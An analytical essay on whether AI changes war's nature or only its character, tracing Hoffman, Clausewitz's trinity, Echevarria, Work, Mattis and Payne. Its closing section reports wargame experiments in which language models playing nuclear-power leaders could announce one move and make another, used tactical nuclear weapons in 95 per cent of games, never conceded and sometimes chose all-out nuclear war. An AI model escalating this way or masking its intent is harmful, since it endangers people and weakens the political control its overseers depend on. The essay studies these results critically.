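# Frank G. Hoffman in the debate over whether AI changes war's nature or only its character

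## What do war's "nature" and "character" mean, and why did AI reopen the question?

Writers on military affairs usually separate the nature of war from its character. The nature of war is what makes it war: violence, a clash between opposing wills, and a political purpose. Its character is how people fight it in a given time and place, which depends on technology, law, culture and society. On this view, replacing muskets with machine guns changed war's character but not its nature. Many officers think the same is true of every new weapon.

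Artificial intelligence has put that belief in doubt, and Frank G. Hoffman is among those who have examined the question at length. Hoffman is an American defence analyst and former Marine infantry officer who did research at the National Defense University in Washington until 2024. He is best known for his work on hybrid warfare, in which one opponent mixes regular forces with guerrilla methods, terrorism and crime. The definitions above follow his winter 2017–18 article *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?*, which argues that AI can alter war's nature by degrees.

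Nearly everyone in this debate appeals to Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon. He died in 1831, leaving his book *On War* unfinished. His widow published it, and people have argued about what it means ever since.

### The trinity

At the end of his first chapter, Clausewitz describes war as a "wondrous" trinity. Milevski (2026), in *Strategic Theory and Clausewitz's Trinitarian Test*, compares three English translations and finds that they broadly agree on its contents. The first element is hatred and enmity, which work like a blind natural force. The second is the play of chance and probability, which leaves room for a commander's creative spirit. The third is war's subordination to policy, which brings it under reason. The three are usually shortened to passion, chance and reason.

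Clausewitz then links passion to the people, chance to the commander and his army, and reason to the government. Commentators call these groups the secondary trinity. *War's Changing Character and Varying Nature* (Echevarria, 2017) notes that Clausewitz linked them only loosely, writing that each tendency belongs "more" to its group. Soldiers feel hatred too, and governments can act irrationally. In the 1990s some critics treated the groups as the trinity itself and declared Clausewitz obsolete, since militias and terrorists were now fighting wars without a state. Most scholars now reject that reading. If the trinity consists of forces rather than groups, replacing soldiers with machines does not refute it. The question is then whether passion, chance and reason still act on a war that machines largely fight.

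Clausewitz writes that a theory of war should hold itself between the three tendencies like an object suspended between three magnets. Milevski connects this image with the mathematician Henri Poincaré's result that an object pulled by three or more forces moves unpredictably. Hoffman changes the image slightly, describing the magnets as attracting and repelling one another rather than theory as suspended among them. The difference matters little, because Clausewitz also says directly that the tendencies are "variable in their relationship to one another" and that a theory that fixed this relationship would be useless.

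So the three tendencies are always there and their relations vary. Is that a fixed nature or a changing one?

### The case for a fixed nature, and Echevarria's reply

Hoffman cites two writers for the view that war's nature is fixed. The strategist Colin Gray stated it most broadly, writing in a 1999 book that "nothing essential changes in the nature and function" of strategy and war. On this view, anything that does change is part of war's character.

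The historian Williamson Murray counts friction as part of war's nature, along with the fog of uncertainty in which commanders work. Friction is Clausewitz's word for the errors, accidents and uncertainty that make simple things difficult in war. Enthusiasts for information technology had promised to lift the fog with better sensors and networks. Murray answered that no amount of computing power can anticipate how an enemy will adapt "in unexpected ways". Sensors may find every tank on the battlefield, but an enemy who learns how the sensors work will start doing something else, and the old data will then be a poor guide.

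Methodical planners find this argument hard to answer. It is a good reason to think that uncertainty will not disappear from war, but a much weaker reason to think that the amount of uncertainty cannot change.

Antulio Echevarria, a historian of military thought, argues that Clausewitz believed war's nature changes, and that officers who cite him for the opposite view misread him. Echevarria does not try to prove that Clausewitz's belief was correct. He first cites two documents, drafted in 1812 and 1813, in which Clausewitz wrote that the French Revolution had changed the nature of war. In the first, Clausewitz wrote that governments before 1789 fought with moderation and caution, like two duellists settling an affront, and that ordinary people took part only when pressed into service. Then the Revolution stirred up popular passions, and in 1793 the French government decreed the *levée en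 masse*, which put the whole citizenry at the state's disposal. Napoleon inherited an enthusiastic army, so he could take bigger risks, try to destroy enemy armies where earlier generals had manoeuvred around them, and aim at something close to conquest.

A change in war's character, in who fought and how, had therefore changed its nature by raising the level of enmity and widening the political aims. Clausewitz kept this idea, calling the nature of war "composite" and "variable" in a chapter of *On War* that he revised between 1828 and 1830. Echevarria thinks this proves that war's nature is not immutable.

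As a reading of Clausewitz, this is strong but not conclusive. The documents of 1812 and 1813 spoke for a group of officers, not for Clausewitz alone. The history behind them is also shaky, as Echevarria admits. Frederick the Great put battle deaths in the Seven Years' War, supposedly one of the restrained eighteenth-century conflicts, at some 853,000, and by 1762 the war had bankrupted virtually every major state in it. Echevarria also says Clausewitz believed that eighteenth-century war had changed its nature in a way contrary to its *true* nature. A defender of the fixed view can reply that if wars can fall short of a true nature, something stays constant while they vary. Echevarria's own conclusion is fairly restrained. He writes that usually only the character of war varies, and "every now and then its entire nature changes".

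### The chameleon

Much of the quarrel depends on one sentence, in which Clausewitz compares war to a chameleon. Melvin (2022), in *Revisiting the Translators and Translations of Clausewitz's On War*, prints the German beside two of the English versions. Clausewitz wrote that war changes "seine Natur" (its nature) somewhat in each particular case. J. J. Graham, the first English translator, kept the word "nature" in 1873. F. N. Maude changed it to "colour" when he revised Graham's text in 1908. In Michael Howard and Peter Paret's 1976 translation, which became the standard edition, war "slightly adapts its characteristics to the given case".

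Readers of Clausewitz in Maude's edition, or in Howard and Paret's, could reasonably conclude that he thought war changed on the surface but stayed the same beneath, as a chameleon does when it changes colour. In the original German, however, Clausewitz wrote that war's nature itself changes.

The 1976 wording reached many readers. Strachan writes in *Michael Howard and Clausewitz* (2022) that Howard used to cite sales of 200,000 copies and was particularly pleased that American war colleges were reading the book. Many English-speaking officers will have read the chameleon passage only in this version, which leaves out the disputed word. Strachan also lists liberties that the two editors took elsewhere, such as inserting the adjective "political" to gloss the text and often changing "war" to "campaign".

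Hoffman cites a 2007 book by Strachan for the point that Clausewitz wrote "Natur", and that the original implies something more significant than Howard and Paret's English. The German wording does not settle the question, though, because Strachan's *A Clausewitz for Every Season*, published in The American Interest the same year, treats the chameleon as an image of war's *outer* character and names violence as war's essential element. The two positions are compatible if violence is constant and much of the rest can change.

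Others rely on the opening of the sentence, which in Howard and Paret's English calls war "more than a true chameleon". Echevarria (2019), in *When the Clausewitzian Trinity is Not Paradoxical*, takes this to mean that war can change on the inside as well as the outside. James Dubik, a retired US Army general, made a similar case in a 2018 article for the Association of the United States Army. He called the claim that war's character changes but its nature does not a "sacred mantra", and thought the second half was wrong. But the German sentence says that war is *not only* a chameleon but also a trinity, so "more than" supports their reading less than they suggest. The word "Natur" (nature) supports it better, although "etwas" (somewhat) counts against it.

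Strachan later judged the whole passage so compressed that people can read it in many ways, and philology probably can't settle its meaning any further. The translation affects whether those who believe war's nature is fixed can claim Clausewitz's support. Whether they are right about war is a separate question, since, as Echevarria says, modern officers are free to disagree with Clausewitz.

### Work and Mattis

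By 2017 the question had spread beyond academics to defense officials. The US Army's training command suggested that year that coming technology might "challenge the very nature of warfare itself", a forecast that Hoffman quotes. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense and a former Marine officer, went further at an AI conference in May. Breaking Defense's *War Without Fear* (2017) reports that he was starting to believe "very, very deeply" that AI would change the nature of war as well as the way people wage it. He said he knew of no greater sin in his profession.

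Work summed up war's nature as a collision of will, fear, uncertainty and chance, and he had doubts about two of these, fear and uncertainty. He asked how fear plays out when much of the action takes place between unmanned systems. He expected learning machines to reduce some uncertainty by giving more commanders *coup d'oeil*, the quick grasp of the truth of a situation that Clausewitz counted as part of genius. But he also expected AI to add uncertainty and bring plenty of surprise. Analysts can guess at a new Russian tank's capabilities by watching it in a Red Square parade, but an enemy's AI capabilities become clear only in battle. And no one had yet seen enough AI systems working together in a network to know how they would interact.

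None of this depended on weapons that choose their own targets, which Work ruled out for the United States at the time. He gave the example of a weapon launched with a prioritized list of five targets. If it could not find the fifth, it would have to dive into the ocean or destroy itself.

James Mattis was the secretary of defense and a retired Marine general known for thinking hard about war. On 17 February 2018, on a flight home from Europe, a reporter asked him whether AI was making war less human in its essential nature. Mattis said he was "certainly questioning my original premise that the fundamental nature of war will not change", but did not have the answers yet, according to the Department of Defense transcript, *Press Gaggle by Secretary Mattis En Route to Washington, D.C*. Mehta (2018) reported the same words in *AI makes Mattis question fundamental beliefs about war*.

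Mattis was only voicing a doubt, though people sometimes cite this as a conversion. He listed courage, fear and cowardice as parts of war's nature, but also equipment and technology, which most writers would put under character. He assigned the chameleon to character without hesitation. He doubted that people would ever drop out of war altogether, because at some point a human has to do something, even if it is only to open the garage door and let the machines out.

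### Three things the phrase can mean

Work and Mattis had slightly different concerns. Before Mattis spoke, Hoffman had already asked what it means to say that the nature of war has changed. He asked whether one of its elements must disappear, or whether it is enough for the elements to become more or less important. He suspected that people who believe war's nature is fixed had set the standard for change too high. His questions leave three ways to interpret the phrase, and much of the disagreement about AI comes from people using different ones.

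A change in war's nature can mean that war loses a defining element or gains a new one. Mattis, for example, said that if war ever ran "completely on automatic pilot" while people merely watched, it would no longer serve a political purpose. Violence would continue, but war would have lost one of its defining elements. How much that matters depends on which element a writer considers essential. Strachan, writing in 2007, thought it was violence. The Clausewitz scholar Terence Holmes reports that the French thinker Raymond Aron saw the service of policy as the commanding principle of the whole trinity, in which case a war without a political purpose would have lost its most important element.

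A change in war's nature can mean a change of degree, in which every element stays but their strength and relations shift. The standard example is the *levée en masse*. Wars had passion, chance and political direction before and after 1793, but in Clausewitz's account passion was far stronger afterwards and pushed governments toward larger aims. Echevarria and Dubik mean this kind of change, and Work mostly does too.

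Or the phrase can loosely describe a change in conduct, which is only a change of character. Mattis's example was the drone. He called "unmanned aerial vehicle" one of the most misnamed weapons in the American arsenal, because someone flies it, someone else watches over the pilot's shoulder, and other people decide whether to load bombs on it. No one is aboard, but people still do the fighting and make the decisions.

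Gray and Murray can accept any number of changes in how war is conducted. Murray's point about adaptive enemies also rules out one change in war's elements, the end of uncertainty, but it does not rule out changes of degree. If any shift in the balance of elements counts, however, almost every war changes the nature of war, and the word no longer separates what lasts from what varies. Echevarria's "every now and then" partly guards against this, though he does not say how large a shift has to be.

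The test of whether war's elements have changed is far harder to meet. Milevski, writing in March 2026, sees virtually no coming development that could free strategists from having to face passion, chance and reason. He allows one arguable exception, an AI that can do strategy itself, for which he cites Kenneth Payne, a British scholar who ties strategy to human psychology.

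## What does Hoffman say AI changes in war?

### The seventh military revolution

Hoffman's 2017–18 article builds on the work of the historians MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray, who define a "military revolution" as an uncontrollable change that transforms society and the state as well as armed forces. They counted five. In Hoffman's version of the list, the first is the system of states that followed the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, when governments used taxes and banks to pay for wars and professional armies. Then come the French Revolution with its conscripts, the Industrial Revolution with mass production, the two world wars with their bombers and aircraft carriers, and nuclear weapons. The information revolution is a sixth, still under way. Hoffman adds a seventh, the autonomous revolution, which combines machines and computers.

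Hoffman takes his definition of autonomy from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. An autonomous system can independently work out several courses of action and choose among them to reach a goal, using information about the world, itself and the situation. Some weapons came close to this long ago, such as a German torpedo in the Second World War that steered by sound. The American Aegis and Patriot missile defences also already have some autonomy. Hoffman considers the combination of machine learning with robots and unmanned vehicles to be new.

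The French Revolution is on this list and is also Clausewitz's example of a change in war's nature, so including autonomy might suggest that war's nature will change again. But Hoffman's entry for the autonomous revolution consists of weapons and software: robot swarms, self-organizing defences, data analytics, and learning programs. None of these compares with conscription, which changed what citizens owed the state. Hoffman makes his case for social change in his analysis of the trinity.

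Hoffman's forecast of a military revolution is also odd, because the definition he borrows makes such revolutions unforeseeable. In *Healthy Skepticism about the Future of Disruptive Technology and Modern War*, the text of a November 2018 talk at West Point, Hoffman (2019) calls the seventh revolution "my own thought experiment into the unknowable future". His dates warrant the same caution. The 2017–18 article puts deep-learning AI at least a decade away, but the Go program it describes, which worked out its own strategy in three days of simulated games, already used deep learning.

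### Passion, chance and reason

Hoffman expects AI both to inflame public passion and to calm it. Governments can use automated messages on social media to do either to their own people, and their enemies can target those people in the same way. He admits that propaganda is old, but algorithms let its makers send more of it, more often, and tailor it to each reader. He points to the Chinese Communist Party's hope that AI will help with "social management", and to a US Army War College study for the claim that this kind of manipulation lets small actors have outsized strategic effects.

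Robots may make the public less interested in war, because people whose sons and daughters are not at the front have less reason to follow it or to care about the army. A government could then fight what Hoffman calls cabinet wars, an old term for wars that rulers waged over minor interests without involving the people. It could also fight them for longer, because few of its own soldiers would die. Soldiers who fight from a console might stop seeing themselves as professionals who accept danger on society's behalf.

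Clausewitz described a similar cooling. According to Echevarria, he believed that even danger and friction diminished in the restrained wars of the eighteenth century, when the people were largely left out. Robot armies could therefore reverse some of the effects of the *levée en masse*. Clausewitz counted both the earlier restraint and its end as changes in war's nature, so if Hoffman is right about the public, this precedent is his best evidence that AI could also change war's nature.

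Hoffman may be wrong, though. He also suggests that a public used to robots could see any decision to send people into combat as proof that policy had failed, which would constrain the government. If so, robots would make small wars easier to start and large ones harder. The article has no data on how publics have reacted to drone campaigns, so it is hard to judge from it which effect would be stronger.

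Hoffman mostly agrees with the traditionalists about chance. Machines don't get tired or frightened, so some of the friction that comes from people should shrink, at least in tactical fighting. But other friction takes its place. Robots break down, algorithms degrade, and a system that learns in the field may adapt in ways its makers never intended. It may also interact unpredictably with enemy machines or with others on its own side. At headquarters, AI should make intelligence clearer and correct some human bias, but a staff that relies on a database will miscalculate badly if the enemy has got into it. Hoffman still expects AI to sharpen a commander's *coup d'oeil* into what he calls a "cyber d'oeil". He doesn't claim to know whether the total amount of friction will rise or fall.

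His analysis of reason, the part of the trinity that covers political direction, begins with cost. If unmanned weapons make war cheaper in lives and votes, leaders may choose it more readily. He quotes the British scholar Christopher Coker's warning that leaders could become "intoxicated" by the idea of precise, risk-free war. Then there is speed. James Cartwright, a US Marine general, predicted that commanders would one day have microseconds to decide where they now have minutes, and others have warned of "hyperwar", in which machines fight too quickly for people to follow. (Hoffman writes, in both the article and the talk, of vehicles that travel faster than light. He presumably means sound.)

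Hoffman asks whether the speed AI brings to war takes civilians and policy out of it altogether. Political direction might pass to machines, weaken or disappear, and he wonders whether that would change war's nature or "just its conduct".

### An attack too fast for a decision

Suppose dozens of drones and missiles attack a warship from several directions off a hostile coast during a crisis, and the crew has seconds to respond. In *Winter Isn't Coming, but HAL's Grandkids Are*, a review of Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, Hoffman (2018) describes such a crew as only nominally "on the loop". An operator on the loop supervises the weapon and can overrule it, but here no one could react in time, and everyone's life depends on an algorithm. Hoffman concludes that somebody must authorize the response in advance.

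Political direction is still present in this case. Someone decided to send the ship, and someone decided when its defences could fire without human approval and what they could fire at. Those decisions still govern what happens when the crew can only watch. Political direction would disappear if automated systems on both sides kept responding to each other until the fighting had grown into a war that no government had chosen. Hoffman sees some risk of this, since he says that political control "may degrade" if self-learning robots act independently, but that is a much weaker claim than saying it would disappear.

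Someone who thinks only the conduct of war has changed can point out that governments have always told officers in advance when to shoot. On this view, the ship's software is a set of standing orders carried out automatically. For shooting down incoming missiles, this seems right to me only in the sense that any government would accept it, because no president wants to be consulted about each missile and the crew would have fired anyway.

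It seems less right if the advance authorization covers striking back. If the system may also attack the launch sites on shore, a leader must approve that attack weeks beforehand, without knowing who will fire on the ship, whether they will mean to, or what diplomats will be discussing that day. Governments sometimes choose not to retaliate rather than widen a war, and a standing order to retaliate gives up that choice. Political direction then comes earlier and is weaker, because the people exercising it know less.

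Hoffman writes that autonomy "could weaken the role of political direction" by pushing responses down to "lower echelons", which suggests junior officers as well as machines. He also warns that leaders who suspect an enemy of tampering with their command systems will stop trusting the information from those systems. In a crisis, this distrust could make them rash, or slow to call off a response that has already begun.

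So the speed of the attack doesn't by itself determine how much control a government gives up. Against the same missiles, it would give up little by delegating only defence but a good deal by delegating retaliation.

### How war's nature can change and endure

Near the end of the 2017–18 article, Hoffman seems to give opposite answers to the question in its title. He writes that "autonomy will change the nature of war in several ways", but on the next page he writes that war's essence as "politically directed violence" will remain its most enduring aspect.

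His claims are consistent if he means a change of degree. He draws on Echevarria, who wrote in 2003 that new weapons can raise or lower the amount of violence or uncertainty in war but will probably never remove either. Political direction can likewise weaken without disappearing. Hoffman puts this more clearly in the West Point talk than in the article. He says in the talk that violence, politics and chance will "certainly remain", and that the relationship among them will change. The article lists "human factors" instead of politics among the things that will remain, so Hoffman seems to have clarified his position within a year.

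He has sometimes sounded bolder. CNAS's *Getting to grips with military robotics*, a press article excerpted on the Washington think tank's site, reports that he believes the new technologies could possibly change war's nature as a contest of wills. It quotes him as saying that will, fear, decision-making and even human genius "may be less evident", which is still a difference of degree. If machines do more of the fighting, the will of the soldiers facing each other could matter less.

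A claim about degrees is weak because hardly anyone needs to reject it. Gray could accept that political direction was tight in one war and loose in another, and still say that nothing essential had changed. Clausewitz himself said that relations within the trinity vary. If Hoffman means only that AI will make them vary, he has applied Clausewitz to a new case without contradicting anyone.

Garard and Friedman (2019), in *Clausewitzian Alchemy and the Modern Character of War*, show how close the two sides of the debate can get. They think the dominant relationships among the components of war's nature are changing, but that war's nature is not. Their abstract lists three shifts in war's *character*: warfare has collapsed, strategy now intersects with politics, and political power has fragmented. The links between passion, chance and reason on one side and people, army and state on the other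 are no longer those of Clausewitz's day, and in their view strategists should learn the countless ways these can be "alloyed". They say that all this supports Clausewitz.

Hoffman could agree with nearly all of that. He disagrees with Garard and Friedman about whether the nature of war consists only of its components or also of how they relate. Their metaphor supports his view more than theirs. Steel and cast iron are both mostly iron with some carbon, but the different proportions make them different materials, and cast iron is more brittle. Metallurgists can say roughly where steel ends and cast iron begins, at about two per cent carbon, but Hoffman, like Echevarria, gives no such threshold for a change in war's nature.

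Hoffman's specific predictions are easier to dispute than his general thesis. He could be wrong that robots make long wars easier to sustain, or that faster attacks weaken civilian control. I would give these predictions more weight than the word "nature". But his theory allows that AI may inflame the public or bore it, and may free governments to fight or restrain them, so it will fit almost any war. He needs to specify the conditions under which each effect appears.

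### New elements

Hoffman went a little further in his 2019 *Orbis* article, *Squaring Clausewitz's Trinity in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, which describes war's nature as "largely enduring" but "not immutable". In the abstract, he still holds that war's essential elements are always present and that technology alters them. He adds that AI will bring a "new source of rationalism" into war and that, decades from now, this source of calculation and genius may deserve recognition as a new element.

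A new element in the trinity would change what war consists of, and Gray could not dismiss that so easily, but it is also much harder to establish. A new source of an existing element is not usually a new element. Newspapers became a new source of wartime hatred, for example, and no one added them to the trinity. If machine calculation helps governments pursue their aims, it belongs under reason, and if it helps commanders exploit luck, it belongs with chance and genius. To count as a separate element, it would have to affect war in some way that neither of these covers. The abstract says this "may well" happen and places it decades away, which is about as strong a claim as the argument can support.

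In June 2026 Hoffman again proposed adding to the trinity, this time without waiting for future machines. In *The Pentagonian Test*, a guest essay in the military writer Mick Ryan's newsletter, Hoffman (2026) argues that Clausewitz left out the physical side of war. Clausewitz built the trinity from moral and psychological forces, and compared the spirit of soldiers to a sharpened blade and physical strength to its wooden hilt. He also used wrestling to show that people can fight without weapons. Hoffman thinks this reflects Clausewitz's time, when military technology had barely changed for a long time and large-scale industry had not yet arrived. Clausewitz had seen what social and political forces could do in the French Revolution, but had seen nothing comparable from machines.

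Hoffman adds technology and economics to passion, chance and reason, making five elements. He says that a theory which ignores the financing of war, the production of war materials and the contribution of technology is "just as useless" as one that ignores any of the other three. In his 2017–18 article, by contrast, he treated technology as one of the influences on war's character. If technology now belongs among the basic elements, a new weapon alters one of them directly, and the line between character and nature becomes even harder to draw. Hoffman hedges, however, calling the missing aspects of war "very important if not essential".

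Matt Armstrong, who writes on public diplomacy and information warfare, objected almost at once. In *Nickel and DIMEd*, Armstrong (2026) calls the model an example of the "Polygon Fallacy", the belief that strategists can cope with a complicated world by adding sides to a diagram. David Maxwell, a specialist in irregular warfare, had already suggested an octagon. Armstrong says technology is not a separate side of the diagram, because it changes physical conditions, speeds up chance and alters political aims at the same time.

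Armstrong's criticism is partly unfair, because Hoffman complains in the same essay about people who draw the trinity as a fixed triangle, and he describes his five elements as magnets that act on one another. But Armstrong's main point is good, and Hoffman's earlier work supports it. In 2017 Hoffman explained the effects of autonomous weapons, one of the most disruptive technologies he could think of, through passion, chance and reason, without needing a fourth heading.

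### Milevski's test

The title of the June essay recalls Milevski's March article. Milevski treats the trinity as a test that any theory of war has to pass. A theory fails if it explains war by one of the three forces and neglects the others. On this reading, Clausewitz's call for "balance" means that a theorist must keep all three forces in view even when one dominates a given war, because each will matter somewhere in the war's causes, conduct or consequences.

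Milevski applies the same test to war plans, since a plan is a theory about how to win. His example is Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, whose planners overlooked how hostile Ukrainians had become since 2014 and left no room for accidents. The plan therefore failed on both passion and chance.

Hoffman's 2017–18 analysis passes Milevski's test, which asks whether a theory is complete. It traces autonomy through all three forces and covers effects that a study of speed alone would miss, such as a public losing interest in a war. A forecast of hyperwar that considered only reaction times would fail. Passing doesn't show that war's nature has changed, however, because a theory can be complete whether it describes the forces as stable or shifting.

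Hoffman's pentagon implies that Milevski's test is incomplete. The opening of *The Pentagonian Test* doesn't name Milevski, but if production and technology can decide wars, as it argues, a theory that passes his test could still mislead a general. Milevski partly allows for this. He accepts that some theories may be more exhaustively accurate than the trinity, and says one might question whether it is the definitive standard. He prefers it because it captures so much with only three forces. Hoffman's opening argument is about what the trinity omits, so it doesn't answer that preference for economy.

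To overcome it, Hoffman would need a war that passion, chance and reason together can't explain. The long war in Ukraine is a more promising case than its opening weeks, because both armies came to depend on how many shells and drones they could obtain. Milevski explains Russia's failure in the opening weeks without mentioning factories. Even for the long war, a defender of the trinity could say that governments decide what to produce, that public feeling determines how long people will pay for it, and that enemy strikes and bad luck disrupt it. Hoffman would have to show what that explanation leaves out.

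## Would machines that make strategic decisions change war's nature?

Milevski allowed one possible exception, an AI that makes strategy itself, and cited Kenneth Payne, who teaches at King's College London. Payne asks what happens when something other than a person decides how to fight a war, while Hoffman mainly asks how AI affects the forces acting on it.

### Strategy and the human mind

In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the journal *Survival*, Payne (2018) argues that AI could be a bigger break for strategy than the atomic bomb. He treats strategy as the use of violence for a purpose when the situation is uncertain and the stakes are high. Until now every strategist has been human, with a mind shaped by evolution, a body and a culture. Gunpowder, steam and tanks changed the means available to strategists but not their minds.

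Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample. The American strategist Bernard Brodie reportedly said, on hearing of the atomic bomb, that everything he had written was obsolete. The political scientist Robert Jervis later argued that the weapons were revolutionary because, once both superpowers could retaliate after a first strike, the losing side in even a limited war could destroy the winner. Payne accepts that this required new thinking but points out that threats, bluffs and misjudgments of an opponent's nerve were familiar before 1945. Some Cold War theorists hoped to replace them with game theory. But in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy and his advisers improvised in confusion and fear, and Payne doubts that this was a weakness.

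AI might take the fear out of strategic decisions. Payne did not expect a machine to turn on its makers any time soon, but he worried that it might solve a problem differently from how the people who set it would if they had its speed and brainpower. Governments often find out what they want, and how badly, only after the fighting starts, and wounded prestige can make them fight harder. A machine told beforehand to protect its country's credibility might keep escalating after the government had changed its mind.

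The 2018 article refers to the "psychological essence" of strategy, and Payne connected this to the nature of war in a podcast interview with the Carnegie Council (2021). He said that violence, emotion and chance would remain, but that AI would change decision-making, which he considered part of war's nature. This may be a bolder claim than Hoffman's, because if human decision-making is an element of war, handing it to machines removes that element. But the usual list of violence, opposing wills and political purpose doesn't include decision-making, so Payne has to show that it belongs there.

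### A defender who doesn't mind losing

Payne's best evidence is about defence. Clausewitz thought defence was stronger than attack, and that an attacker who pressed on too long would pass a "culminating point" and lose the advantage. Payne thinks this is partly psychological, and sums it up as "What we have, we hold." The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people dislike a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and that they take bigger gambles to avoid losing.

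Suppose two states with equal armies are fighting over a province worth 10 units to either. If people feel losses about twice as strongly as gains, the state that holds the province will accept up to 20 units of damage to keep it, while the other will accept only 10 to take it, so the attacker gives up first. If machines without this bias decide for both sides, each will accept up to 10, and the defender is no longer more determined than the attacker. Payne concludes that AI should favour the attacker, who also has the initiative and can make good use of a machine's speed. Shaffer (2019) found the same conclusion in Payne's 2018 book *Strategy, Evolution and War*, along with a warning that AI would speed up the first steps to war.

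Payne's example is good, but it proves less than he wants. Defenders also benefit from terrain, fortifications and short supply lines, which don't depend on anyone's feelings. The same bias also makes losing governments reckless. A machine without it might accept a loss where a frightened cabinet would gamble, which would end some wars sooner.

The example also leaves open whose preferences the machine should follow. If the public would sacrifice 20 to keep the province, a machine that stops at 10 surrenders something its own side wanted to fight for. Its designers could program the public's attachment back in, but that would also restore the defender's advantage. So the example best illustrates Payne's worry about the gap between people and the machines acting for them. That gap threatens political direction, which is already on everyone's list.

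### Hoffman's augmented commander

Hoffman keeps a human commander in charge and asks how much AI could improve that commander's judgment. Clausewitz wrote that the knowledge behind *coup d'oeil*, a commander's grasp of the battlefield, cannot be "forcibly produced by an apparatus of scientific formulas and mechanics". Hoffman suggested at West Point that Clausewitz may prove wrong. In his "cyber d'oeil", software that has absorbed large amounts of data supports the commander's intuition. He is unsure how far this will go. In the 2017–18 article, Hoffman writes that AI will rarely displace *coup d'oeil* entirely, and in the next sentence that *coup d'oeil* will be "replaced—or at least augmented".

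At West Point he also proposed "System 3", which would combine a person with a machine to get the most from both. The name extends Kahneman's division of thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. System 3 is not yet a developed theory, and Hoffman said that much more research was needed on how people think with AI. It also may not capture what Clausewitz meant by coup d'oeil, which Rapin argues in *Clausewitzian Coup d'Oeil* differs from modern ideas of "strategic intuition". A system could therefore help officers recognize patterns faster without giving them genius. Hoffman seems to see this, since he locates human genius in knowing when to break the rules that the software follows.

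Hoffman's 2017–18 article and Payne's Survival article don't cite each other, but the two men expect many of the same things. Both think that the first big effects will be tactical and that speed will make human control harder. Both expect machines to correct some human bias, such as excessive optimism. They also think AI will make it easier for states that fear casualties to use force, though Payne adds that this could deter aggressors who had counted on nobody intervening.

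By 2021 Payne also expected people and machines to share strategic work. He compared this to "centaur" chess, in which players consult a computer before they move. Hoffman sees the machine mostly as an instrument that makes the commander better, while Payne thinks it is a different kind of decision-maker, with its own way of weighing risk. Hoffman came closest to Payne's view in *Squaring Clausewitz's Trinity in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, where he credited AI itself with a possible new form of "genius".

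His more recent writing on command returns to augmentation. Hoffman (2025) reviewed the anthology *Human, Machine, War* and criticized one contributor for valuing faster decisions over better information. He thought the book's argument was best stated in a passage saying that technology complements human judgment and does not simply replace it. Two AI models, GPT-4 and Claude Opus, wrote that passage for the editors. Hoffman's assessment of it roughly follows the division of labour he recommends, in which a human expert checks the machines' work.

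A few months later, he was more worried about the humans in human-machine teams. In *AI and Critical Thinking*, Hoffman (2026) cites research from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University suggesting that chatbots can reduce critical thinking. He fears that students who depend on them will become officers with "flabby thinking", less able to challenge a model's output. He still expects teams to outperform individuals, and he thinks a good model could help counter groupthink in a staff where everyone defers to rank. He writes that the human commander "should remain the dominant partner".

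But the commander will not be the dominant partner in practice if officers can't question a model's recommendations. Payne's non-human decision-maker would then be shaping strategy without anyone having given it authority. Hoffman's worry about education therefore supports Payne's view better than anything in Hoffman's earlier analysis of the trinity.

### Payne's experiments

Payne was cautious about machine strategists in his 2021 book *I, Warbot*. Emma Salisbury's War on the Rocks review, *Warbots*, explains that he used three kinds of creativity described by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. He argued that machines were excellent at exploring a known set of possibilities, could at best appear to combine ideas in new ways, and could not transform the problem itself, which made them good at tactics and bad at strategy. In the Carnegie Council interview, Payne said he expected people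 to have a role in strategy "for the duration of my lifetime", because machines struggled with questions such as what an enemy intends and how hard it will fight.

Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, later tested whether language models respond to losses as people do. He had five models choose repeatedly between a safe option, a moderate risk and a big gamble, all with the same average payoff. In a border dispute, the models chose to match the enemy's move about 75 per cent of the time when the scenario stressed losses, and about 32 per cent when it stressed gains. Otherwise they negotiated. The pattern reversed in a scenario about changing careers. When Payne removed the story and left only the mathematics, the two models he tested this way never preferred one option over another.

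This undercuts Payne's 2018 example. He had written that AI "is not susceptible" to these human tendencies, and that it was neither embodied nor "encultured". Language models have no bodies, but they learn from an enormous amount of human writing and evidently pick up some human attitudes to risk from it. If a machine strategist inherits our fear of loss, it is less alien than Payne first supposed. Baptiste Alloui-Cros, who later worked with Payne, had already used AI's human biases to argue that war's nature would not change. A reply in Military Strategy Magazine agreed that Alloui-Cros was probably right about the AI then available.

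His next experiment made the models look stranger. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

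At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight concessions, even when they were losing badly. Nuclear threats and strikes made the opponent de-escalate only a quarter of the time. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice pushed GPT-5.2 into it from a lower level.

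Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also considers the possibility that the human taboo on nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks, because no crisis has yet tested it hard enough.

The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a player that made any concession was likely to lose territory. No people played the same game for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether a player feels no fear or just has nothing to be afraid of. Payne does cite a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. By his summary, it found the models significantly more aggressive. That comparison is better evidence that machines decide differently from people.

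Payne's earlier results also suggest that the rules mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both experiments. In the English-language crises of 2025, where escalation didn't raise the average payoff, the five models chose the most aggressive option once in more than 700 decisions. The two experiments differ in other ways, but models' tendency to escalate isn't fixed if they almost never do so in one set-up and nearly always do in another.

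Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested. Others have also studied the subject, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends it to proliferation and arms control.

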